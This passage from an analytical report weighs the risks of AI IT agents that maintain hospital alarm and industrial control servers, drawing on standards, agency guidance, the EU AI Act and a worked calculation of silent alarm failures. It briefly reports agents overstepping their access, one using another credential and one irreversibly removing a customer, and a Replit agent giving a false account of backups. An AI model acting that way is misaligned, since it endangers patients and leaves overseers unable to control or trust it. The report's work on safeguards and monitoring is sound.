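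To support a claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the upper edge of the level 3 band, the agent therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. An agent that fails once in 1,000 trials on average would have about a 5% chance of getting through them all. A claim of below 1 in 100 needs about 300 clean trials, and a claim of below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. A single failure raises the requirement for 1 in 1,000 to about 4,700 trials. A perfect record on a test the size of SREGym, which has 90 repair problems, would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 30.

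If each repair on a copy of an alarm server took five minutes, a company could run 3,000 trials in under eleven days. Making the trials independent and representative is harder. Running 30 repairs 100 times each gives 3,000 results, but they provide little evidence about a 31st type of repair, which the agent might always get wrong. The copy may also differ from the live system in the detail that causes trouble.

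Research on self-driving cars has met similar difficulties. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that its statistical methods work largely regardless of the technology, but that machine learning needs extra care over problems such as over-fitting, where a model does well on the examples used to build it but worse on new ones. An agent's developers could cause a similar problem by rewriting its instructions until it passes a fixed set of repairs.

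The framework also criticises ISO/PAS 8800, a guide to AI safety in road vehicles, for assuming that somebody has already turned an acceptable accident risk for the whole car into a target error rate for the AI component. According to the framework, that is not true of cars that drive themselves under some conditions and hand control back to the driver. An IT agent in a hospital usually has no such target either. A plant could use the layer calculation to set one, but it would first have to decide which safeguards the agent can affect.

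An update weakens the evidence further, because the 3,000 trials tested only one model with one set of instructions and tools. A new version may be better on average and still fail at a repair the old one handled well. The earlier trials are still some guide if the change is small, but the company can't assume the 1 in 1,000 figure holds for the new version. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the company may not know that its figure is out of date.

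*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) suggests other measurements that could help. The framework looks at an agent's whole sequence of actions and records how often the agent does something unsafe, whether it waits for confirmation and whether people can interrupt it. It offers these measurements as evidence for a functional-safety analysis and does not claim to be a functional-safety standard. For alarms, the unsafe-action rate would be useful only if it counted unnoticed changes to alarm limits, and being able to interrupt an agent helps little if it has already finished.

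Human technicians do not have a proven failure rate of 1 in 1,000 either. Industry relies instead on training, written procedures, a second person's check and a test after the work. It would be unfair to demand 3,000 clean trials from an agent that does the same maintenance under the same checks. The demand makes sense when a company wants to drop those checks on the grounds that the agent is reliable, or to let the agent decide whether a process is safe.

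### Standards for AI in safety functions

IEC 61508 predates language models, but its 2010 edition does mention artificial intelligence for correcting faults, and marks it as not recommended in software for safety integrity levels 2 to 4. This advice was written for AI built into the safety software, not for an outside agent such as one that logs in to repair a server.

The first international document devoted to the subject is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, which means it gives information and sets no requirements. It covers three situations:

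- AI carries out part of a safety function, for example by deciding from camera images when to stop a machine.
- AI controls the equipment, and a conventional safety function keeps it safe.
- Engineers use AI to design or develop a safety function.

The second arrangement largely avoids the problem of proving a failure rate for the AI model. If a model controlled the pump at the tank, a conventional safety system could still close the valve. The company would need reliable evidence that the valve works, but much less evidence about the model. This approach works when a simple measurement, such as the fuel level, shows that something is wrong and a simple action makes the process safe. Hospital wards rarely meet both conditions.

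ISO and IEC are developing actual requirements in a new technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI's project description explains that existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt AI. According to DIN, the German standards institute, the first part will set requirements for the same broad uses as TR 5469, and companies are to apply it together with existing functional-safety standards. The third part contains examples, and its committee draft was open for comment until 11 April 2026.

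An agent that changes the safety controller's program would fit the development category fairly well. An agent that frees disk space on a SCADA server is harder to place, because it neither performs nor develops a safety function but could still stop the alarm an operator depends on. IEC 61511 already requires a company to assess the effect of a proposed change to the safety instrumented system, whoever makes it. The SCADA server gets less protection because it is outside that system.

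### What nine security agencies advise

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight other agencies covers AI in operational technology, including language models and agents. It warns that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information. It therefore says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. It holds people ultimately responsible for functional safety.

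CISA and its partners prefer that plants send data one way, out to an AI system that has no permanent connection back into the plant's network. A model could predict that a pump will fail next month, and an engineer would decide what to do. A wrong prediction might lead the company to replace the pump too early or too late, but the model could not change the pump's alarm limit.

The one-way design suits analysis better than maintenance, because an agent can't repair a SCADA server it can't reach. CISA allows for new connections, which should go through the company's normal approval and its controlled entry points for remote access. A company that gives an agent such a connection loses the main benefit of the one-way design, so it needs other limits on what the agent can do once inside.

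The agencies also advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They note that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Engineers can handle AI recommendations through existing change control. If the AI changes control logic itself, the company should add points at which a person has to step in, such as when a reading passes a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees. A threshold works only if the agent can't change it. An agent that can raise the limit on the tank's level alarm may also be able to raise the level at which a human decision is required.

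If the AI fails, the process should revert to conventional automation or manual operation. CISA recommends setting thresholds for this in advance, such as a minimum accuracy. A company can follow that advice when an AI model controls the tank's pump, because the old control program can take over. The advice helps less after an agent has changed an alarm limit, because switching off the agent leaves the wrong limit in place, and an accuracy threshold may never detect it. The agencies' advice to keep a record of a known good state is more useful in this case, because staff can compare the current settings with the record and restore the correct ones from a backup.

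Some other recommendations would also help people find an agent's mistakes. Logs should record the AI under its own identity, separate from those of employees and ordinary machines. Companies should test AI away from live equipment first and ask suppliers for a way to turn AI features off. Operators should keep practising manual work, since people who rely on AI can lose the skill to run the plant without it.

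Under the guidance, companies should also compare an AI system's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 10,000 readings a day and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000. It raises 10 false alarms a day, or about 300 a month. If the equipment has one real fault a month, an operator has to pick it out from 300 false alarms, so even this low error rate could cause alarm fatigue.

The document states that its guidance is voluntary and imposes no requirements. It also notes that current AI standards mostly concern ordinary IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure. NSA (2025), one of the agencies involved, summarises the advice on adoption as using AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

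The American Hospital Association told its members that the guidance could also inform their use of AI in the physical plant. John Riggi, its adviser on cybersecurity and risk, gave energy control, ventilation, life-safety systems, door access and alarms as examples. These systems closely resemble industrial equipment, so a hospital's engineering department could apply much of the advice directly. Riggi did not mention patient monitors. The principle of sending data out without a connection back would suit research on recorded heart rhythms, but not an agent that maintains the central station.

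In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and international partners published newer guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It says agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure, and recommends introducing them gradually and keeping them to low-risk tasks, with human oversight and strictly limited privileges. In August, the directorate described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request and could not undo the removal.

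The advice to choose low-risk tasks leaves open how a company should judge the risk. On an alarm server, even a routine task such as removing duplicate messages could block a warning.

### The EU AI Act after the delay

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding and puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, and design the systems for logging and human oversight. Organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months.

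These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on why a system counts as high-risk.

| Use of AI | How EU law treats it | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | High-risk under the AI Act's list of uses | 2 December 2027 |
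| Medical device, or safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the device | High-risk under the AI Act, alongside medical-device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of machinery | Mainly under machinery law, to which the European Commission must add similar requirements | By 2 August 2028 |

AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* also places critical infrastructure in the December 2027 group. However, the Act's list includes gas supply but not petrol pipelines, so it would not clearly cover a line like Olympic's.

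The July regulation redefined "safety component". A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation or efficiency does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Suppose the maker of a central station adds an AI feature that sorts alarms to make the screen easier to read. The feature should count as a safety component if a sorting error could hide a dangerous heart rhythm, even if the maker describes it as a convenience.

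It is less clear how the law applies to a general IT agent. Its provider sells it for office and maintenance work, so it has no safety purpose. Its failure could endanger patients if it works on an alarm server, but the legal wording is a component "of a product or of an AI system", and an agent that logs in to the server with a technician's account is not obviously a component of it. On the most natural reading, the high-risk requirements would not cover the agent, though a regulator or court could decide otherwise. But a hospital that assigned the agent to decide which heart alarms to forward might itself take on the legal duties of a provider.

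The Act is firmer about AI in medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that only a narrow group falls outside the high-risk category, such as certain low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) complains that industrial AI won an exemption and medical devices did not. MedTech Europe represents manufacturers, who wanted to meet the AI requirements through medical-device law alone.

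They may still get much of what they wanted through a separate proposal that the Commission published in December 2025. According to Osborne Clarke, another law firm, it would move medical devices to the part of the Act that now covers machinery, where the Act applies only to a limited extent. The effect on patients would depend on whether medical-device law then took over the requirements for logs and human oversight.

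A manufacturer that lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore install an AI monitoring product in 2029 that is legal but has never had to meet those requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some that public hospitals use, must comply by 2 August 2030.

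## The same loss of monitoring as an outage and as an agent's error

A hospital can lose its alarms for a few minutes with everyone aware of it, or for half a day without anyone knowing. A calculation for a hypothetical ward shows that this difference matters a lot and depends little on whether an AI agent was involved.

### One ward, two failures

The ward has 40 telemetry patients and no bedside monitors. Assistants at a central station dismiss false alerts, and any alert they don't dismiss goes automatically to the nurse's phone. The arrangement copies one that Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center used in 2014, described in *Telemetry monitor watchers reduce bedside nurses' exposure to alarms* (Journal of Hospital Medicine, 2017).

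In the first version, the central station and the forwarding server crash. Staff see the dead screens, start the downtime procedure and reach every bedside within 15 minutes. In the second, an IT agent finishes a repair on the server at 19:00 and leaves forwarding switched off. The screens look normal, the assistants assume that alerts are reaching the phones, and nobody finds the fault until 07:00.

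The expected number of emergencies during each gap is:

patients × emergencies per patient-day × days unnoticed

The middle figure is hard to choose, because most irregular rhythms on telemetry are not emergencies. *Effectiveness of Telemetry Guidelines in Predicting Clinically Significant Arrhythmias in Hospitalized Patients* (Dhillon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 1,932 days of monitoring in New York and found 389 irregular rhythms, but no sustained ventricular tachycardia and no ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping. At Bayview, no one was resuscitated for either rhythm or for a stopped heart during 4,044 patient-days of telemetry.

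Cardiac arrests are easier to count. *Diverging Trends in Treated In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest in Intensive Care Units* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) reports 339 treated arrests in 1,445,003 patient-days on the general wards of a South Korean hospital, or one per 4,263 patient-days. That rate covers all ward patients, with or without telemetry. *Location of In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest in the United States* (2016) reports a separate rate for telemetry wards, but Lee and colleagues point out that it divides by the whole hospital's bed-days, which makes it too low to use here.

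With the South Korean rate, the outage gives 40 × 1/4,263 × 1/96, or about 0.0001 arrests. The silent failure gives 40 × 1/4,263 × 1/2, or about 0.005. The second figure is 48 times the first, whatever the arrest rate, because 12 hours contain 48 quarter-hours.

| Emergency | Patient-days per emergency | Outages per emergency in the gap | Silent failures per emergency in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
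| Treated cardiac arrest, general ward | 4,263 | 10,200 | 213 |
| Life-threatening ventricular rhythm, cardiology department | About 830 | 2,000 | 42 |
| Call to the emergency team for a heart problem | About 160 | 400 | 8 |

The second row uses *Life-threatening ventricular tachyarrhythmias in the cardiology department* (2016), which found these rhythms in 0.6% of 10,741 admissions, and assumes an average stay of five days. The third row uses *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* (Cantillon, Burkle and colleagues, 2019). At Cleveland Clinic, 1,326 of 72,199 telemetry orders led to such a call, and the calculation assumes each order ran for its full three days. Bedside staff made those calls, so they would have noticed many of the problems without telemetry.

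A missed alarm is not always fatal. In the American registry, 19.3% of patients who had an arrest on a telemetry ward survived to leave hospital, compared with 10.6% on unmonitored wards, after adjustment for differences between patients. If monitoring explained the whole gap, losing it would cause about one extra death in every 11 or 12 arrests, or one per 2,500 silent failures of this kind. Monitoring probably explains only part of the gap. *Management and prevention of in-hospital cardiac arrest* also mentions more nurses per patient and better access to resuscitation equipment. But the estimate leaves out arrests that an earlier alarm might have prevented.

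If bedside alarms still worked and people within earshot caught 80% of emergencies, only a fifth would depend on the forwarded alarm, and both figures would fall by 80%. The ratio would stay at 48 unless staff listened more carefully for bedside alarms during a known outage, which they probably would.

The silent failure can also be much rarer than the outage and still matter as much. A ward that has four 15-minute outages a year loses one hour of monitoring annually. One 12-hour silent failure every 12 years would double that average.

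The ratio of 48 understates the harm from the outage, however, because it is based on the assumption that patients are safe once staff reach them. If the outage lasted 12 hours and staff making repeated visits missed one emergency in ten, the silent failure would be only about eight times as bad as the outage. A week-long outage with the same miss rate would be worse than the 12-hour silent failure, and ransomware can cause hospital outages of that length.

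Nurses might not notice 12 hours without messages. At Bayview, the assistants stopped 87% of alerts, and about 2,700 reached nurses' phones in two months. At that rate, the invented ward would get about 13 messages overnight, or one or two for each of ten nurses, so a quiet phone would seem normal. A program that counted messages for the whole ward would be much more likely to detect the gap.

### What changes when an agent makes the mistake

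A failure can be evident or silent whether or not an agent causes it, although the comparison so far has paired the outage with an evident failure and the agent with a silent one. The agent at PocketOS caused an evident failure, and the alarm software at FirstEnergy stalled silently with no agent involved. The table separates whether an agent caused the failure from whether the failure was evident.

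| | Evident outage | Agent's silent error | Where the difference comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Equipment or software stops working | A permitted change has a harmful effect | Silent failure; a technician can make the same change |
| Visibility | Screens go dead | Screens look normal | Silent failure |
| Speed | A bad update can reach many machines in minutes | One command can take seconds | Partly the agent |
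| Sites hit at once | Possibly every customer of a shared product | Usually one hospital, or many if a supplier uses the agent | Mostly shared software |
| Reversal | Repair starts at once but may be slow | Repair may be quick but starts late | Silent failure |
| Records | Staff agree that something broke | The log may name an employee, and the agent's account may be false | Partly the agent |

Speed matters most when a task covers several wards. A technician who edits the forwarding rules for ten wards may hear a complaint from the first before reaching the third. An agent could finish all ten within a minute. A script could too, but a colleague could read the script before it runs. A hospital can slow an agent down by making it change the rules for one ward and then wait for a test before continuing.

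Agents could also repeat a mistake across hospitals. Two copies of the same model, given the same task, may well make the same wrong edit, whereas two technicians may misunderstand an alarm rule in different ways. The copies would rarely make the edit in the same hour, so a hospital that found the fault and knew its cause could warn others.

A supplier's agent could affect all the wards it serves at once. If alarm forwarding stopped for 30 days on 1,000 wards like the one described above, the calculation gives about 280 cardiac arrests without a forwarded alarm. Philips' disabled analysis step shows that a failure in a shared service can be this widespread even when no agent is involved.

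Using an agent could make records better or worse. The program that runs the agent can save every command automatically, which is more than investigators had at Olympic, but this works only if the agent has its own user account and cannot edit the saved commands. The agent's explanation is weaker evidence than those commands, as the Replit agent's false statement about backups showed. A person's explanation can also be impossible to confirm, as the technician's was in Aurora.

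### People make the same mistakes

People appear to have caused all the silent losses of patient monitoring described so far, and nobody has shown that agents make such mistakes more often. *Nurse Competence on Physiologic Monitors Use* cites an FDA report of 566 alarm-related deaths. The Joint Commission attributed most alarm-related deaths to alarm fatigue, a human problem that predates agents. Banning agents would not by itself remove the causes a hospital already has.

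This is a good reason not to write separate safety rules for agents when the same rule should apply to technicians. But adding an agent can still change the risk, because the number of faults also depends on how many changes are made. Suppose a technician makes 50 changes a year to an alarm server, and one in 50 leaves a silent fault. An agent that makes 500 changes a year, with a silent fault in one of every 250, is five times as reliable per change. But it still leaves two silent faults a year, compared with the technician's one.

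Agents may well make more changes, since cheap maintenance is part of their appeal. Human technicians also have colleagues who see how they work. A colleague reported the technician in Aurora, though only after a patient had died. No one sees how an agent works alone at night unless the hospital arranges for someone to watch it.

### Agents could find faults sooner

Silent failures last because nobody is checking for them, and an agent can check all night. It could compare every alarm limit with the previous day's, or count the events that enter and leave a server. Under the formula, finding a fault in 15 minutes instead of 12 hours reduces exposure as much as making such faults 48 times rarer, a reduction that no training programme for technicians is likely to achieve.

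An agent can do most of this with read-only access to settings and logs. It needs permission to change settings only if it also makes the repair, which a person can do once the fault is known. The benefit is therefore a much stronger reason to let agents inspect alarm systems than to let them alter those systems.

If the same agent both causes faults and shortens them, the hospital has to weigh the two effects. An agent that doubles the number of faults and halves the time each one lasts leaves the total time without monitoring unchanged. It reduces that total only if it shortens faults by a larger factor than it increases their number. None of the tests of agents described earlier measured both effects.

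The agent should also not be the only check on its own repair. If it mistakes two alarm names for duplicates, it may take the missing messages as proof that the repair worked. An ordinary program that lists every changed setting would show the change regardless of the agent's mistake. It would also list many harmless changes, but an agent could help a clinician sort them.

### Access limits and change control already exist

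PocketOS, Amazon and Replit would probably all have avoided their losses with controls that engineers have recommended for decades. An agent that has no account on the alarm server cannot edit the alarm rules. If every edit also goes through change control, an agent's proposed changes are reviewed like anyone else's. On this view, hospitals need to enforce the access and change-control rules they already have.

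Withholding permission to change alarms is a nearly complete safeguard for an agent that only clears disk space or manages office accounts. It is weaker when the agent's task is to change the alarms, because the agent then needs that permission.

These controls also act mainly before the change. Suppose change control stops nine of every ten harmful edits. The tenth lasts as long as it would have without the control. If staff normally take 30 days to find such a fault and a daily test cuts the average to 12 hours, the test alone reduces exposure by a factor of 60. Both measures together reduce it by a factor of 600. The objection is right that hospitals should start with access and review, but they still need a way to find the harmful edits that get through.

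### Test alarms from an independent system

As with the tank's valve, a fault lasts on average half the interval between tests, so the 12 hours in the example already assume that the hospital tests its alarms once a day. To reduce the average to 15 minutes, as in the outage, the hospital would have to test them every half hour, which is practical only with automation.

The hospital could connect a rhythm simulator to a spare transmitter and register it as an extra bed. Every half hour, the simulator would produce a dangerous rhythm, and a separate computer would check that a message reached a test phone. At Bayview, the assistants had 15 seconds to stop an alert for a suspected lethal rhythm before it went to the nurse, so on a similar ward, a test message that had not arrived within a minute would clearly indicate a fault. The computer should report the failure by a route that does not use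 the forwarding server. It should also show the time of its last successful test, so that staff can tell if the computer itself has stopped working.

Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022) simulated critical heart rhythms in working hospital units and compared how efficiently different monitoring systems notified a first responder. Hospitals can therefore run such tests during normal care. The researchers did not look for settings that an agent or technician had broken.

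Testing with one extra bed would miss faults confined to other beds, such as a wrong oxygen limit or an outdated nurse assignment. Testing all 40 beds every half hour would produce 1,920 messages a day, compared with about 27 real ones at Bayview's rate. The test messages would have to go to a test phone to avoid alarm fatigue, so the nurses' own phones would need a separate check, perhaps once a shift.

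### Credentials that cannot alter alarm settings

An IT agent's account should be able to restart a service or read its logs, but not edit limits, pauses or forwarding rules. The evidence for this comes from incidents such as those at PocketOS and in Aurora, not from trials.

This limit would not prevent indirect damage. A restart can load default settings, and a network change can block messages that the server still sends. The agent may also find another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did. Before relying on the limit, the hospital should use the agent's account to try to change an alarm on a copy of the system and confirm that the attempt fails.

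### Suppressions that expire

Technicians sometimes have to suppress alarms during a repair. If each suppression ended after an hour unless a nurse renewed it, a forgotten one would leave the ward without those alarms for at most an hour, instead of the twelve hours in the example. The central station should show the suppression and the time left. An agent should not be able to renew a suppression on its own, because it could keep doing so to finish its task.

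MISO's forgotten trigger is the clearest case for making bypasses expire automatically. Under IEC 61511, industrial companies are already expected to limit how long a bypass lasts. Automatic expiry can fail, as it did on the heart monitor in the Danish notice, so staff need to test it.

Expiry does not undo a change that the software treats as permanent. The edited rule that drops one name for ventricular tachycardia would stay in place, and so would a lower oxygen limit. If a timer runs out during a repair, nurses can also get a burst of false alarms, so whoever is doing the work needs a warning beforehand.

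### Rehearsed reversal

A saved copy of the correct settings is useful only if staff can restore it under pressure. A rehearsal on a test system could reveal a missing password, a backup that doesn't open or, as at Olympic, a spare computer that shares the fault. No one appears to have measured how much time such rehearsals save when staff have to restore an alarm server.

Restoring earlier settings can create a new silent failure. If a doctor tightens a patient's oxygen limit at 10:00 and staff restore the 06:00 copy at noon, they erase the doctor's change. Staff should compare the two versions before restoring the old one and have a nurse confirm each patient's limits afterwards.

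Staff also have to find out what happened while the alarms were off. At Bayview, the central station kept all of a patient's alerts until the telemetry order ended. On a ward with similar records, a clinician could review the alerts from 19:00 to 07:00 and examine any patient whose alerts showed a dangerous heart rhythm. If the fault had stopped the central station from detecting rhythms, there would be no alerts to review, and someone would have to read the stored heart tracings.
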